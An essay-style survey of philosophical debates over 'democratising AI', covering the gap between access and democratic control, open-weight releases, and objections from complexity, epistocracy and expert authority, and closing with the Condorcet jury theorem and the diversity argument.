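# Myths and misconceptions about democratising AI, and how philosophers have responded to them

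## What "democratising AI" means, and why access is not control

"Democratising AI" can mean making artificial intelligence systems cheaper and easier to use, bringing more people into building them, sharing the money made from them more widely, or giving the public a say in decisions about them. Technology companies made the phrase popular. Microsoft adopted it in 2016, and Meta used it in 2022 when it shared a large language model (a system that learns from huge amounts of text to produce its own) with outside researchers. Political philosophers also took it up, mostly to mean public decision-making, and since about 2020 they have argued over whether ordinary citizens can, need to or should share in governing AI.

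The systems at issue are mostly machine-learning systems, which engineers train on large quantities of data instead of writing out rules. The systems pick up patterns in the data and apply them to new cases. A few firms do most of the training of the largest systems, and so make most of the choices about them. Nearly everyone who uses the phrase "democratising AI" worries about that concentration. They disagree about the remedy, often without noticing, because they use the same phrase for all the proposed remedies.

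### Four meanings

*Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) lists several meanings of the term, based on how AI companies use it, and most later writers start from that list.

Democratising the use of AI means making it easier for a wide range of people to operate AI systems. One example is Microsoft's promise to take AI "from the ivory towers and make it accessible to all". This usually involves lowering prices and simplifying interfaces, and in some regions providing a decent internet connection.

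Democratising development means helping more people to design and build AI systems. In the BigScience project, for example, more than a thousand volunteers worked over about a year to produce BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages. The start-up Hugging Face coordinated the project, and the French government funded it.

Democratising AI can also mean sharing the money it makes. Seger and colleagues speak of democratising "profits", while *4 ways to think about democratizing AI*, a summary of a blog post by Seger, uses the broader word "benefits". One proposal is the Windfall Clause, which would bind a firm that signed it to give away a meaningful share of its profits in any year when they exceeded a large fraction of the world's economic output, such as one per cent.

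Democratising AI governance means giving more people influence over decisions about whether and how to use, build or share an AI system, and who may do so. The philosopher Ting-an Lin discusses San Francisco's Stop Secret Surveillance Ordinance in *“Democratizing AI” and the Concern of Algorithmic Injustice*. According to Lin, the ordinance banned facial recognition tools in policing and required "meaningful public input" for decisions about funding, acquiring or using surveillance technology.

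These aims can conflict. Suppose a firm has trained a powerful model and the public, when asked, prefers that only licensed laboratories have it. Seger and colleagues point out that carrying out this wish democratises governance but hinders the democratisation of development, since outsiders cannot build on a model they cannot access. The San Francisco ordinance was also a public decision that narrowed the use of a technology. Benefits can also be democratised without democratising use. Few people outside pharmaceutical research need an AI system that searches for new drugs, and a malicious user could use one to find toxins for chemical weapons. A society could restrict the system to a few supervised users and still make the medicines available to everyone.

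Seger and colleagues conclude that democratic governance of AI takes precedence over wider use, wider development and shared profits. They argue that these three are good only so far as they fit the interests and values of the people they affect, and that a society finds out whether they do through democratic processes. This is a strong claim, because a majority might vote to withhold a harmless tool from a minority who badly need it, and the minority would still have a valid complaint. But we can safely draw the more modest conclusion that calling wider access "democratic" does not settle whether it is desirable, since a democratic decision might favour or oppose it.

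### How a public can decide

Lin describes democratic practices as ways of deciding collectively that treat people as equals. Theorists of democracy differ over what that takes.

On the aggregative view, democracy consists in fairly combining the preferences people already have, typically by voting, and accepting the result. The mathematical discipline behind this view is social choice theory, which studies rules for turning conflicting individual preferences into a single decision. The view's well-known weakness is that a majority can outvote the same minority every time, even when the procedure is perfectly fair.

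Deliberative democrats think democracy consists in people exchanging reasons as equals before a vote, so that participants may change their minds. Because this is hard to arrange among millions, they favour the mini-public, a group of citizens chosen by lot who learn about an issue, discuss it and report a view. In 2019 Britain's National Institute for Health Research convened two citizens' juries, one form of mini-public, on how to balance the accuracy of AI systems against their explainability, roughly how easily people can see why a system gave the answer it did. Another form, the deliberative poll, has more members and fewer meetings, and organisers survey the members' opinions at the end. Choosing members by lot matters in both because, as Seger and colleagues note, participants in open consultations select themselves, so the results have only a weak claim to represent everyone else.

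None of this is control yet, because a jury's report may bind a company or be ignored. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) therefore treats democratic governance as having levels, from bare consultation to substantive collective power. Democratic control of AI is the upper end of this range, where arrangements give the public, as equals, real power over whether and how to build and use AI.

Such power would operate through the choices made in building a machine-learning system, which Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) identify in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*. The first is whether to build a system for the purpose at all. Later choices concern the training data, the labels that human annotators attach to the data, the model's architecture, and the objective that training rewards. Each choice affects people who have views about it, or would if they knew. Bachmann and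 colleagues concede that few members of the public will want to pick an architecture, but many may care about properties that depend on it, such as energy use or bias.

Bachmann and colleagues also distinguish collective control from alignment, the technical work of fitting a system's behaviour to human values. The distinction is useful because a firm could survey a million people and adjust its model to their answers, yet still decide alone whom to ask, what to ask them, and whether the model should exist. The people surveyed would have supplied data without necessarily exercising any power.

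### The slip from access to control

The first misconception belongs to enthusiasts rather than sceptics. It holds that AI becomes democratic as more people get to use it.

The argument that AI becomes more democratic with each new person who has it uses "power" in two senses. Its premises are roughly that concentrated power is undemocratic and that AI gives power to whoever has it. In the first premise, the power that democrats object to concentrating is power over other people and the terms on which they live. In the second, it is mostly the ability to get things done, such as drafting a letter or writing a program. A free chatbot gives someone that ability but no say over the data the company trained it on or the requests the company tells it to refuse, and the company can withdraw it next month.

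*What's Democratic About 'Democratizing AI'?*, by Acosta-Navas, Kugelberg and colleagues, illustrates the gap between access and control with two comparisons. In the 1950s, parents could buy their children the Gilbert U-238 Atomic Energy Lab, a working kit for measuring the radioactivity of materials that included uranium. More recently, 3D printing has let anyone with a printer and the raw materials make plastic firearms, which may get past metal detectors. Access widened in both cases, but hardly anybody regards the result as a gain for democracy.

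The kit and gun examples show only that spreading a thing is sometimes bad. A defender of the slogan can accept this and still say that uranium was democratised, but unwisely. Answering that defender requires a premise about what democracy is. Acosta-Navas and colleagues hold that at its heart is a fair, free and equal procedure for deciding matters of public concern. People who bought a kit gained no say in whether shops should sell them. Both examples also involve extreme danger. Wide access to a translation tool is clearly welcome, and the essay accepts that democratising access to AI need not be a bad thing.

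Some companies also say they mean to spread AI's benefits and use it for the "social good". Acosta-Navas and colleagues respond by asking who decides what is good and who gets how much of it. People disagree about this and need a procedure for deciding, so promising to share the benefits still leaves open the question of how AI should be governed.

Lin finds that wider access to AI both helps and harms people. Lin assesses these effects in terms of algorithmic injustice, a social arrangement, partly created by AI, that puts undeserved burdens on large groups while giving others unearned advantages. Wider use can help reduce this injustice. For example, Google developed a system that screens for diabetic retinopathy, a cause of blindness, and deployed it in India, which has far too few eye doctors for the number of people with diabetes. Refusing to spread such a tool would leave the existing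 inequality in place.

But wider use also spreads the harm a tool can do. People have used image-editing AI to make humiliating fake pictures of women, and text generators to write propaganda. A tool can also do harm without anyone intending it. Lin cites an algorithm that systematically underestimated how much care Black patients needed, and its use in many US hospitals made the harm widespread.

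In Lin's account, widening AI development also has a mixed record. Apple once launched a "comprehensive" health-tracking app that could not track menstrual cycles, an omission that a design team with more women would very likely have caught. But most new AI developers build on models and datasets that a few large firms have already made. Lin draws on earlier work on "algorithmic monoculture", in which many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. For example, five employers might buy hiring software from five small firms that have each adapted the same underlying model. If the model undervalues a certain kind of applicant, all five employers will reject that person, though their decisions appear independent. Hundreds of new firms could enter such a market without making its judgements any more varied.

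Lin describes this as a risk, and its seriousness depends on how much the new developers change the model. A team that retrains a model heavily on its own data may remove the shared flaw. Lin adds that more development uses more energy, and that environmental damage tends to fall hardest on groups already badly off. These are reasons to examine each case of wider access, but they don't justify keeping AI in few hands, and Lin does not claim that they do.

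### Open weights as a check on power

Open weights provide a better defence of access than the slogan does. A model's weights are the numbers set during training. Anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware can run, inspect and alter the model without asking the developer. A company that offers a model only as an online service can raise the price, change how the model behaves, or cut a customer off. A developer can't do any of these things to a copy that someone has already downloaded.

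That limits what a powerful firm can do to others, so access here comes close to control. Even opponents of releasing the most advanced systems grant that release has benefits. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues for keeping such systems closed, but lists independent auditing, adaptation to underserved languages and less dependence on a handful of providers among the benefits of release. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that the computing power needed for AI is concentrated in few countries, and that open weights are one of the most viable ways for countries of the Global South to have their own AI capacity. Gomes argues that restricting open weights would deepen this asymmetry, while the models would still spread where no one could observe them.

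A firm cannot take back an open copy of its model, which limits the firm's power but also creates a problem for the public. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* lists what a developer can do while it hosts a model, which includes monitoring use, revoking access, updating safeguards and shutting the model down. Once someone downloads a copy, the developer can do none of this to that copy. A parliament that later votes to withdraw the model can outlaw certain uses, but it cannot recall the files. In 2023 Meta gave researchers the weights of its LLaMA model case by case, to prevent misuse. Seger and colleagues recount that within a week a single leaker had made the weights available for anyone to download.

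Keeping a model closed leaves the decision with the firm's managers, so it is no more democratic than releasing it. It does keep a later public decision possible, which has some value if such a decision is likely. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a middle course, with tiers of release based on demonstrated safety and the risks of the setting. Someone would still have to decide how much safety is enough, which is again a question of governance. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that publishing weights provides genuine open access but does not determine who governs the data, computing power or documentation behind them. BLOOM does comparatively well by this standard because its makers also had a collective process for choosing and monitoring.

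In *If open source is to win, it must go public*, Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) support open source but doubt that open release will deliver even the access it promises. People can copy and run ordinary software for almost nothing once it has been written, but a large AI model needs costly processors every time it answers a question, and engineers to maintain it. The later stages of training that make a model helpful also often depend on data and methods that firms keep to themselves. Free weights are therefore "inert" for most people. Tan and colleagues compare the situation to a library whose books are free to all but whose catalogue is so large that readers must hire a private guide to find anything.

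The supply is precarious too. In late May 2025, they report, users were downloading one of Meta's Llama models about 6 million times a month from the Hugging Face website. A model from the non-profit group EleutherAI had about 900,000 downloads, and OLMo 2, another openly developed model, had 29,000. So the open models that people mostly used came from Meta, a company that could stop releasing them or tighten the licence at any time. Tan and colleagues respond to the objection that the market already provides cheap AI for everyone by saying, "Access is not governance." They want public money for running models as well as for training them, and publicly accountable institutions to host and maintain them.

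Part of this case may weaken with time. Tan and colleagues acknowledge massive progress in what people can run on their own computers, and as this gets cheaper, the weights become more usable. The argument about governance does not depend on prices. It also applies to their own remedy, public AI, which can fail to provide democratic control just as access can. They list close government control of private companies among the existing forms of public AI, with China's programmes as an example. A state can own the machines and host the models while its citizens have no more say than a company's customers do.

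### The same slip among sceptics

Critics of democratisation sometimes make the same mistake in reverse. They show that universal access to AI would be dangerous, or that only very large organisations can build the biggest models, and conclude from this that the public cannot or should not control AI.

*AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) rightly observes that "democratization" in business talk means only broad access to the use of a technology, not control of it by communities. It then argues that democratic control of large language models is illusory, because designing and producing them takes immense technical and organisational effort and a great deal of energy. It compares such AI to nuclear power, which only powerful bodies can run.

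The premise here is about production, but the conclusion is about control, and people control many things they could not build. Nuclear power is an odd comparison because it supports the opposite conclusion. In 1978 Austrians voted in a referendum against starting up their country's finished nuclear plant at Zwentendorf, and it never opened. Voters could decide this without the rare skills that a central operator would have needed to run the plant. If "control" means that self-organised communities make and operate the systems themselves, then the cost of production is a decisive obstacle, at least for the largest models, but few of those who call for democratic control mean that.

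The argument from misuse makes the same mistake. The danger of putting printed guns or toxin-finding programs in everyone's hands is a reason to restrict access, and a democratic public can impose those restrictions. Seger and colleagues mention legal limits on certain medicines and treaty limits on nuclear weapons as models for what it might choose. To use this danger as an objection to democratic control, a sceptic would also have to argue that the public would choose badly, and worse than whoever decides now. That may be true, but it is a claim about how publics behave, and examples of dangerous access can't establish it.

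### The dispute over the word

*Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) measures how common the narrow use of the word is. The researchers searched for every sentence containing "democra" in papers from three leading machine-learning conferences and the main archive for language technology research, up to 24 November 2023, and found 4,203 passages. They removed names of organisations, examples from datasets and other irrelevant hits, partly by program and partly by hand, which left 916 passages from 506 papers. Two of the researchers then labelled each passage by theme and by the values it connected with democracy.

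"Democratization" was by far the most frequent theme, with 213 papers. Another 67 discussed things that democracy needs or benefits from, 58 discussed dangers to it, and 35 used "democratic" for some mathematical operation, such as giving each of several programs one vote. Papers on democracy in general associated it with debate, deliberation and diversity, while those on democratisation associated it with access, ease of use and low cost. Of the papers on democratisation, 59 per cent named no cause of it and 75 per cent named no goal. The team also read 30 of the papers closely and found none that considered exactly what it was democratising or planned how to do it.

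The two annotators agreed almost perfectly on the themes (0.973, where 1 is complete agreement) but much less on the finer concepts (0.349). A single researcher coded the causes and goals, so those two percentages depend on one person's reading. The search would also have missed papers that discuss public participation without using the word, and it stops in 2023. More importantly, a passing phrase in an introduction is weak evidence of what its writer believes about democracy. The count does show that writers in this literature were calling access "democratisation" and seldom justifying it.

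Subramonian and colleagues want researchers either to engage with democratic theory or to write "access" instead of "democratisation". Seger and colleagues had earlier made much the same proposal. They argue that people who call a release "democratisation" assume, without asking, that a democratic process would have chosen it, and that people who only mean "available to everyone" should say "broad accessibility" and keep "democratisation" for governance.

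Lin would keep "democratising" for the use and development of AI as well as its governance, as long as the speaker makes clear which is meant. AI affects the distribution of power at all of these points, and a vocabulary that covers only governance might lead people to overlook the others. Lin also coined the term "democracy washing" for uses of the label so general that they block scrutiny. Lin's acceptance of several meanings is in some tension with the uranium essay, which Lin co-wrote and which insists that "democratizing AI" should mean collective governance.

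The choice between the two rules makes little substantive difference, since either would prevent the slip from access to control if people followed it. But Lin's rule requires more of speakers and, judging by the counts, they rarely even say what their democratisation is for. That favours the stricter usage in practice. Recent research has moved towards it. Bachmann and colleagues note that the phrase has many senses but use it only to mean democratising governance. From here on, "democratising AI" without further qualification also means democratising its governance.

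### The debate in brief

Annette Zimmermann, Elena Di Rosa and Hochan Kim started the philosophical argument with their call for democratic oversight in "Technology Can't Fix Algorithmic Injustice", a 2020 essay in *Boston Review*. The essay concerned bias in systems built for particular tasks, which they called weak AI. *Award-Winning Essay*, the Hastings Center's notice of a prize the essay won, quotes its central demand for greater democratic oversight of AI "from all members of society" and not only from developers and designers. They cared as much about when that oversight happens as about how widely it is shared. They say that society must be able to ask in advance, "Should we even use weak AI in this domain at all?", in a passage that Downes reproduces in a blog post also titled *Technology Can't Fix Algorithmic Injustice*. They think it makes little sense to hold people to account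 after the damage if nobody outside the industry could raise that question beforehand.

In *Against Democratizing AI*, Himmelreich (2022) opposes the idea that more people should be more involved in more decisions about AI, from development to deployment. His five objections include the claims that such participation has weak grounds, duplicates existing institutions and consumes a lot of resources. His target from the outset is public participation in governance, so he does not confuse governance with access. Lin objects instead that Himmelreich considers only one way of democratising governance, direct and broad participation, and relies mainly on conceptions of democracy that reduce it to elections or to adding up preferences. If Lin is right, a good objection to mass voting on AI might not apply to mini-publics.

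Three years later, Zimmermann returned to the subject with new co-authors in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues, 2025), a paper at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. The paper starts from unsettled disagreements about what democratising AI means and whether it is desirable. It identifies eight "traps", sceptical arguments that seem plausible at first but turn out to be misconceptions, and develops a way of resisting each. It then offers a roadmap for conceptions of democratising AI that avoid these traps. Zimmermann and colleagues accept that democratising AI "may well have drawbacks", but they warn against dismissing it too early and on bad grounds. Someone could accept all their replies and still reject democratic control on better grounds, because rebutting eight weak objections is not an argument in its favour.

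Sceptics claim that democratic control of AI is cosmetic, unhelpful or impossible. These claims are best assessed separately because they need different evidence and cannot all be combined into one argument. For example, if a consultation changes nothing, it cannot also make AI policy worse.

People who call participation cosmetic often want more of it. *Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short*, for instance, distinguishes democratising access from democratising governance, and argues that existing participatory processes are superficial at best and can make unchanged arrangements look equal. One can test this charge by finding out what organisers did with the results. Even if it is true of every exercise so far, it is a criticism of those exercises rather than of participation itself, and it presupposes some idea of what genuine participation would look like.

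Those who call democratic control unhelpful accept that the public could have real power but expect no good to come of it. They may think existing institutions are sufficient, fear that participation would burden the disadvantaged, or think that democracies decide badly. In *How to really democratize AI*, Zimmermann responds to the last of these objections, conceding that the public can be slow, polarised, misinformed and inclined to ignore experts, but answering that control by corporate boards and technology elites is worse. Zimmermann is right to compare the two, since the faults of one decision-maker mean little without knowing those of the alternative, but asserts the comparison more than demonstrates it.

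The remaining sceptics say that AI cannot be democratised, because a few firms already control it, the systems change too fast, there are too many people with too many views, or hardly anyone understands the technology. Zimmermann replies that such fatalism is self-fulfilling: if the public stays passive because it expects to fail, power stays where it is. This reply works against obstacles that consist largely of public inaction, and corporate capture may be one. *Democratic AI is Possible* suggests that firms also have their own reasons to share certain decisions, since doing so may harm them less than reacting to regulation, a forced break-up or a collapse of public trust. Neither reply answers the objection that AI is too difficult for ordinary people to understand, because if citizens really could not form a useful opinion about it, becoming more active would not help.

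## The claim that AI is too complex for citizens to judge

The objection from complexity is usually that citizens should not make decisions about AI because those decisions need technical knowledge that most citizens lack. The argument needs a further premise to get from claims about who knows what to a conclusion about who should have power. The political philosopher Jason Brennan has made one of the most careful attempts to supply that premise, though he was writing about elections, not AI.

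### A right to competent rulers

Brennan defends a form of epistocracy, or rule by people with relevant knowledge. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, Brennan (2011) begins by imagining three bad juries in criminal trials. One ignores the evidence, one reasons from bizarre conspiracy theories, and one convicts the defendant for being a Muslim. It would be wrong to enforce these verdicts even if the defendant were guilty, because the jurors put someone at risk of serious harm without taking proper care. Brennan generalises this into a "competence principle": it is unjust to take away people's life, liberty or property by force, or to seriously alter their prospects, on the basis of an incompetent decision or one made by incompetent or morally unreasonable people.

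Elections, like trials, have serious consequences, and people who disagree with the result cannot opt out. Brennan concludes that citizens should have to show some competence before they may vote, as they do before they may drive, and he discusses an exam on basic social science and the candidates. He would exclude incompetent voters, whereas the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill had proposed a milder scheme in which everyone has at least one vote and the well educated have several.

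Brennan's claim is also comparative. He accepts that restricting the vote may be unjust, and holds only that it would be less unjust than letting everyone vote.

The argument applies fairly easily to AI. Letting software decide which emergency patients a hospital treats first can lead to deaths, and a patient in an ambulance can't compare hospitals and pick another. If voters approve the software without knowing that it misses some kinds of patient more often than others, a patient it misses has much the same complaint as the defendant who faced the inattentive jury.

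But that complaint does not justify the power of the people who make such choices now, because Brennan's principle only disqualifies people from power and does not select anyone to hold it. As Brennan words it, the principle does not apply directly to a software company, which does not use force. The reason behind it still applies, because the company also exposes people to risks they cannot avoid. Engineers who know nothing about emergency medicine would fail Brennan's test, and so would knowledgeable managers who did not care whom they harmed, because he requires moral reasonableness as well as knowledge.

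The jury comparison also supports the case for letting citizens judge AI. Real jurors are lay people who listen to experts such as toxicologists, hear lawyers question them, and then decide. Brennan's bad jurors fail because of inattention, wishful thinking and prejudice rather than a lack of scientific training. He explains voters' ignorance mainly by their incentives. One vote among millions changes almost nothing, so few people study the issues. A member of a panel of eighteen has more reason to pay attention. If Brennan is right about mass elections, his argument counts much more against deciding AI policy by referendum than against using mini-publics.

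### Is AI a special case?

Most people who say that AI is too complex for voters would still let citizens help decide about pensions, vaccines and nuclear power, which are also hard to understand. They think AI is uniquely complex, so ordinary citizens cannot form useful opinions about it. Annette Zimmermann calls this view AI exceptionalism.

Anyone who uses the complexity argument must therefore either defend AI exceptionalism, by showing what AI has that monetary policy or drug approval lacks, or accept that the argument is general and follow Brennan in restricting the vote on everything else as well. Brennan's position is at least consistent. People more commonly hold that AI alone should be off limits to citizens, but they seldom explain why AI is different.

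One possible reason for this claim is that large models are opaque even to the people who build them. Engineers can describe how they trained a model but may be unable to explain why it gave a particular answer. This makes AI unusual, but it also narrows the gap in understanding between experts and everyone else. A better reason might be that AI systems enter so many areas of life that no citizen could keep up with them all. But no engineer could either, and tax law is also too extensive for any one person to keep up with.

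Zimmermann's main reply rests on a distinction between competence and expertise. Expertise is what someone needs to build the next AI system, while competence is the ability to reason through a trade-off, notice the values behind a technical choice and assess what a system would do to people. Someone can decide whether the police should use facial recognition without knowing how to train the model, once they have learned how often it misidentifies people, which people it misidentifies and what happens to them afterwards. Zimmermann aims to enable more people to shape AI's place in society without making everyone an expert.

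The distinction is sound, but whether enough people can become competent is an empirical question, and Zimmermann's evidence comes largely from the classroom. Students from many subjects start Zimmermann's AI ethics courses feeling that they do not know enough, and within a few weeks they are discussing algorithmic bias and privacy with some skill. By contrast, Brennan recalls in *Values-Only Voting?* (2017), a post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, that many students in large introductory philosophy courses could not grasp the most basic issues, even with their grades at stake. Neither account is strong evidence about the public, because university students are not representative of it, and those who choose a course on AI ethics are presumably already interested in the subject.

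"Technical knowledge" is ambiguous, because questions about AI call for several kinds of knowledge. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, by Steingrüber and Baum (2025), separates the technical problem of making a system obey certain constraints from the normative problem of deciding what those constraints should be. The normative problem involves law and manners as well as morality. Taking food from a supermarket's bin may be morally fine but illegal, and talking too loudly in public is legal but rude. An AI system that acts for people has to weigh all three, and no profession trains people to do that. Machine-learning engineers have no special authority on such questions, and it is disputed whether moral philosophers do.

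### Knowing better and being in charge

David Estlund, a philosopher of democracy, argues that even if some people know best what should be done about AI, this would not justify putting them in charge. As Brennan sets out Estlund's analysis, the usual case for epistocracy makes three claims: some political questions have correct answers, some people know more of these answers than others, and their greater knowledge justifies giving them authority. Estlund accepts the first two claims but rejects the third, and he calls the inference from knowledge to authority the "expert/boss fallacy".

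A nutritionist may know exactly what you should eat and still have no right to force you to eat it. You could agree to follow the nutritionist's orders, but Estlund observes in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* that most people never consented to their government, so political authority needs some other basis. In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), part of an exchange in the online magazine Cato Unbound, he argues that if being right were enough to justify ruling, we could decide whether Catholics had a right to rule just by asking whether Catholicism was true. He thinks the argument is no better with "economists" in place of "Catholics", and the same presumably applies to "AI researchers".

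Estlund proposes that expertise can justify power only if the claim to expertise is acceptable to a wide range of people, excluding those whose views are crazy or vicious. The economist Bryan Caplan replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" seems a much more satisfactory reason for being in charge than "because there are more of us". Caplan has a point, since being in the majority does not by itself justify power either. But Estlund's criticism shows only that the argument for expert rule is missing a premise, and it does not assume that majority support could supply that premise.

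Brennan has a cleverer way around the fallacy. He needs to show only that incompetent people should not be bosses, not that experts should be. Excluding the incompetent requires a test of competence, however, and Estlund doubts that anyone could devise one that all reasonable people would accept. In *Why Not Epistocracy?*, Estlund (2003) develops the point against Mill. Education may well make people wiser voters, other things being equal, but educated people might also share some trait that makes them worse voters, and the harm from that trait might outweigh the benefit of their education. His historical example is literacy tests in the American South, where the people who passed were disproportionately white.

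One could adjust for this by choosing, from those who pass, a group that matches the population in race, class and sex. Estlund replies that the group might still contain a higher proportion of racists than the population does, which would be hard to measure, or might share a fault nobody has thought of. He thinks a person could reasonably worry about that, given the history of such schemes.

His worry would apply if only people who passed an exam in machine learning could vote on facial recognition. Many of them would work in the industry or hope to. The organisers could balance the group by sex and income, but they could hardly correct for its enthusiasm about technology, which might affect the vote more than any knowledge the exam had tested.

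*Estlund on Epistocracy* accepts that greater expertise need not bring greater authority, but argues that Estlund's objection does not block every form of epistocracy. Mulligan argues that the objection proves too much, because reasonable people can also object to democracy and every other plausible arrangement. Brennan grants that a voting exam may fail Estlund's standard, but argues that universal suffrage violates his competence principle and is the greater injustice. *Democratic Legitimacy and the Competence Obligation* responds that restricting the vote cannot guarantee a competent decision. That seems right, since someone can pass an exam and then vote carelessly, and Brennan's principle demands competence in each decision.

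Estlund's argument also limits what defenders of democratic AI can claim. They often say that people harmed by algorithms best understand what justice requires. Estlund rejects this kind of argument along with Mill's, because a reasonable person could think that suffering an injustice might also damage someone's judgement. He shows that knowing more does not by itself justify giving any group the power to decide, but he does not claim to have shown that everyone should have an equal vote.

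### Aims for citizens, means for experts

Thomas Christiano, another philosopher of democracy, takes voters' ignorance seriously and proposes a division of labour in which citizens choose society's aims, and legislators and experts find the means. Brennan compares citizens in this arrangement to a yacht owner who chooses the destination and leaves the sailing to a captain, but remains in charge and can dismiss the captain. In the case of AI, the public might decide that a system for allocating social housing should put families with young children first, and engineers would then work out how to build it.

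This division is hard to maintain because technical choices in AI often involve value choices. Suppose a bank uses a model to decide who gets a loan. Two groups have 100 applicants each, of whom 60 in the higher-earning group and 30 in the other would repay, and the model predicts this perfectly. If the bank lends only to those who would repay, creditworthy applicants in both groups have the same chance of a loan, but the higher-earning group gets twice as many loans. If the bank instead gives each group 45 loans, it must refuse 15 people in the higher-earning group who would have repaid and lend to 15 in the other who would not.

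An engineer has to write one of these aims, or some compromise between them, into the model's objective. Neither the instruction "make lending fair" nor the engineer's training determines which to choose, so if citizens only ever state the general aim, the engineer ends up deciding what it means.

Brennan raises the opposite difficulty in his blog post. Citizens cannot choose sensibly between, say, economic growth and environmental protection until they know how much of one they must give up for the other, and finding that out takes social science. Similarly, someone who wants the bank to make equal numbers of loans might change their mind on learning how many borrowers would default and how defaulting would affect them.

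He adds that citizens could not tell whether the experts had served them well. The owner of a yacht can see whether it has reached Bermuda. But suppose voters elect a party whose only aim is to cut unemployment, and unemployment doubles. The party may have failed, or it may have done as well as anyone could in a terrible recession. Voters could not tell which without the expertise they lack. AI policy has this problem too, though less severely where a system's results can be counted. For example, an independent auditor can report how many creditworthy applicants a bank refused, and a citizen can understand the number.

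Aims and means can't be cleanly separated, but it doesn't follow that experts should decide everything. Citizens and experts can take turns working on a question. Steingrüber and Baum describe several mixed arrangements. In one, the public says which considerations matter and experts add any they think are missing. In another, the public settles some kinds of cases and experts settle others. For the bank, engineers could work out the consequences of four or five possible objectives, and a citizens' panel could choose among them. The engineers would still have some hidden power because they would select the panel's options, so the panel would need a way to ask for others.

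### Choosing whom to believe

These arrangements all require lay people to rely on experts, which raises the question of how they can tell good experts from bad ones. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson gives an optimistic answer in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2012). She argues that citizens cannot check complex science directly, but they can make "second-order" assessments of the people who make the claims.

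Anderson suggests looking at four things. The first is expertise, which runs from lay people through scientists in other fields to leading researchers in the field itself. The second is honesty, where warning signs include a record of misconduct or money from someone who profits if the public believes the claim. The third is whether an expert answers objections or merely repeats the original claim, and the fourth is whether trustworthy experts broadly agree. Using climate change as a test, she argues that anyone with an ordinary education and access to the web can easily check these things. But she reports that American public opinion on climate change lagged well behind the scientific consensus. She blames this on how people conduct political debate and thinks democratic reforms might help.

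That gap casts doubt on the claim that the checks are easy. Finding out whether a field has reached a consensus may mean reading surveys of its research literature, which few people with only a school education have learned to do. People also tend to be more willing to believe experts whose conclusions suit their own side.

AI is also a harder case than climate change. Many of the people who best understand the most advanced systems work for the companies that sell them, so Anderson's test for conflicts of interest would cast doubt on much of the best-informed testimony. Experts have reached no consensus on some of the largest questions, such as how dangerous future systems will be. Anderson advises lay people to suspend judgement until experts agree, but a legislature often has to act before then, and leaving things as they are is also a decision.

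This difficulty supports rule by experts less than it may seem to. *Authority and Expertise* argues that experts' instructions can bind people only if following them is easier than weighing the reasons directly. If citizens cannot reliably identify experts or work out what their advice requires, they have no good reason to adopt a policy of obeying them. A sceptic who holds that the public cannot recognise an expert must explain how the public could put the right experts in charge, or why it should accept those who put themselves in charge.

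Panels of citizens make Anderson's checks easier to carry out. Organisers can invite specialists who disagree, make them declare who pays them, and let members question them face to face. But someone has to choose the specialists, and a biased choice could mislead a panel more than the open web would, because members would have reason to trust what they heard.

### What large numbers can and cannot do

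Some defenders of democracy argue that a crowd can judge well even when its members do not. Their best-known support is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a group votes between two options, one of which is correct, and each voter has the same probability p of choosing correctly. Suppose also that the votes are independent, so one voter's mistake doesn't change how likely the others are to make one. If p is greater than one half, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its probability of being right approaches 1 as the group grows. That probability approaches 0 instead if p is less than one half.

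With 101 voters, a correct majority means at least 51 correct votes. To find its probability, add up the probabilities of every such result:

P = Σ C(101, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(101 − k), for k from 51 to 101

Here C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose which k voters are right. When p is 0.55, only slightly better than a coin toss, P, the chance that the majority is right, is about 0.84. With 1,001 voters it rises to about 0.999. When p is 0.45, the majority of 101 voters is right only about 16 per cent of the time, and a larger group is right even less often.

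The answer therefore depends on whether voters are more likely to be right than wrong. Nobody knows this for most questions about AI, and it probably varies by question. People may be good at judging whether they could contest a machine's decision, but bad at judging whether a high benchmark score means a model is safe.

The theorem is just as sensitive to whether voters judge independently. Suppose there is an even chance that all 101 voters copy the same news report, which is right 55 per cent of the time, and an even chance that they think for themselves. Each voter is as reliable as before, but the majority is now right only about 70 per cent of the time. Adding voters can't raise this above 77.5 per cent, because they all make the same mistake whenever they copy a report that is wrong. Millions of people who get their ideas about AI from the same few films, executives and headlines are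 in a similar position.

Steingrüber and Baum note that real voters almost never meet the theorem's original conditions. Mathematicians have proved versions with weaker conditions, but a defender of democracy would still have to show that these conditions hold for the decision at hand. Steingrüber and Baum add that supporters of expert rule can use the theorem too. If five independent experts are each right 70 per cent of the time, their majority is right about 84 per cent of the time, the same as for the 101 citizens. With eleven such experts, the figure is 92 per cent. But the experts may not be independent either, if they trained in the same departments and work for the same firms.

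The theorem also assumes that the question has a correct answer. That is reasonable for "Will this system misdiagnose more women than men?" but much less so for "Should we let machines do this at all?" Steingrüber and Baum point out that people often favour democratic decisions because they doubt that questions of value have answers anyone can establish, and that these people can hardly argue that majorities are good at finding such answers. The theorem supports neither citizens nor experts until someone shows that the voters are competent and independent, and that the question has an answer.

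### The argument from diversity

The political theorist Hélène Landemore bases her case for rule by the many more on solving problems together than on voting. In *Democratic Reason* (2013) she builds on a mathematical result by Lu Hong and Scott Page, often summarised as "diversity trumps ability". In their model, problem-solvers search for the best of many possible solutions. Each searches in a particular way, and when one gets stuck, another continues from there. The most able tend to search in similar ways, so they get stuck in the same places. Under certain conditions, a large enough group picked at random does better than a group of the most able, because someone in it can usually find the next improvement.

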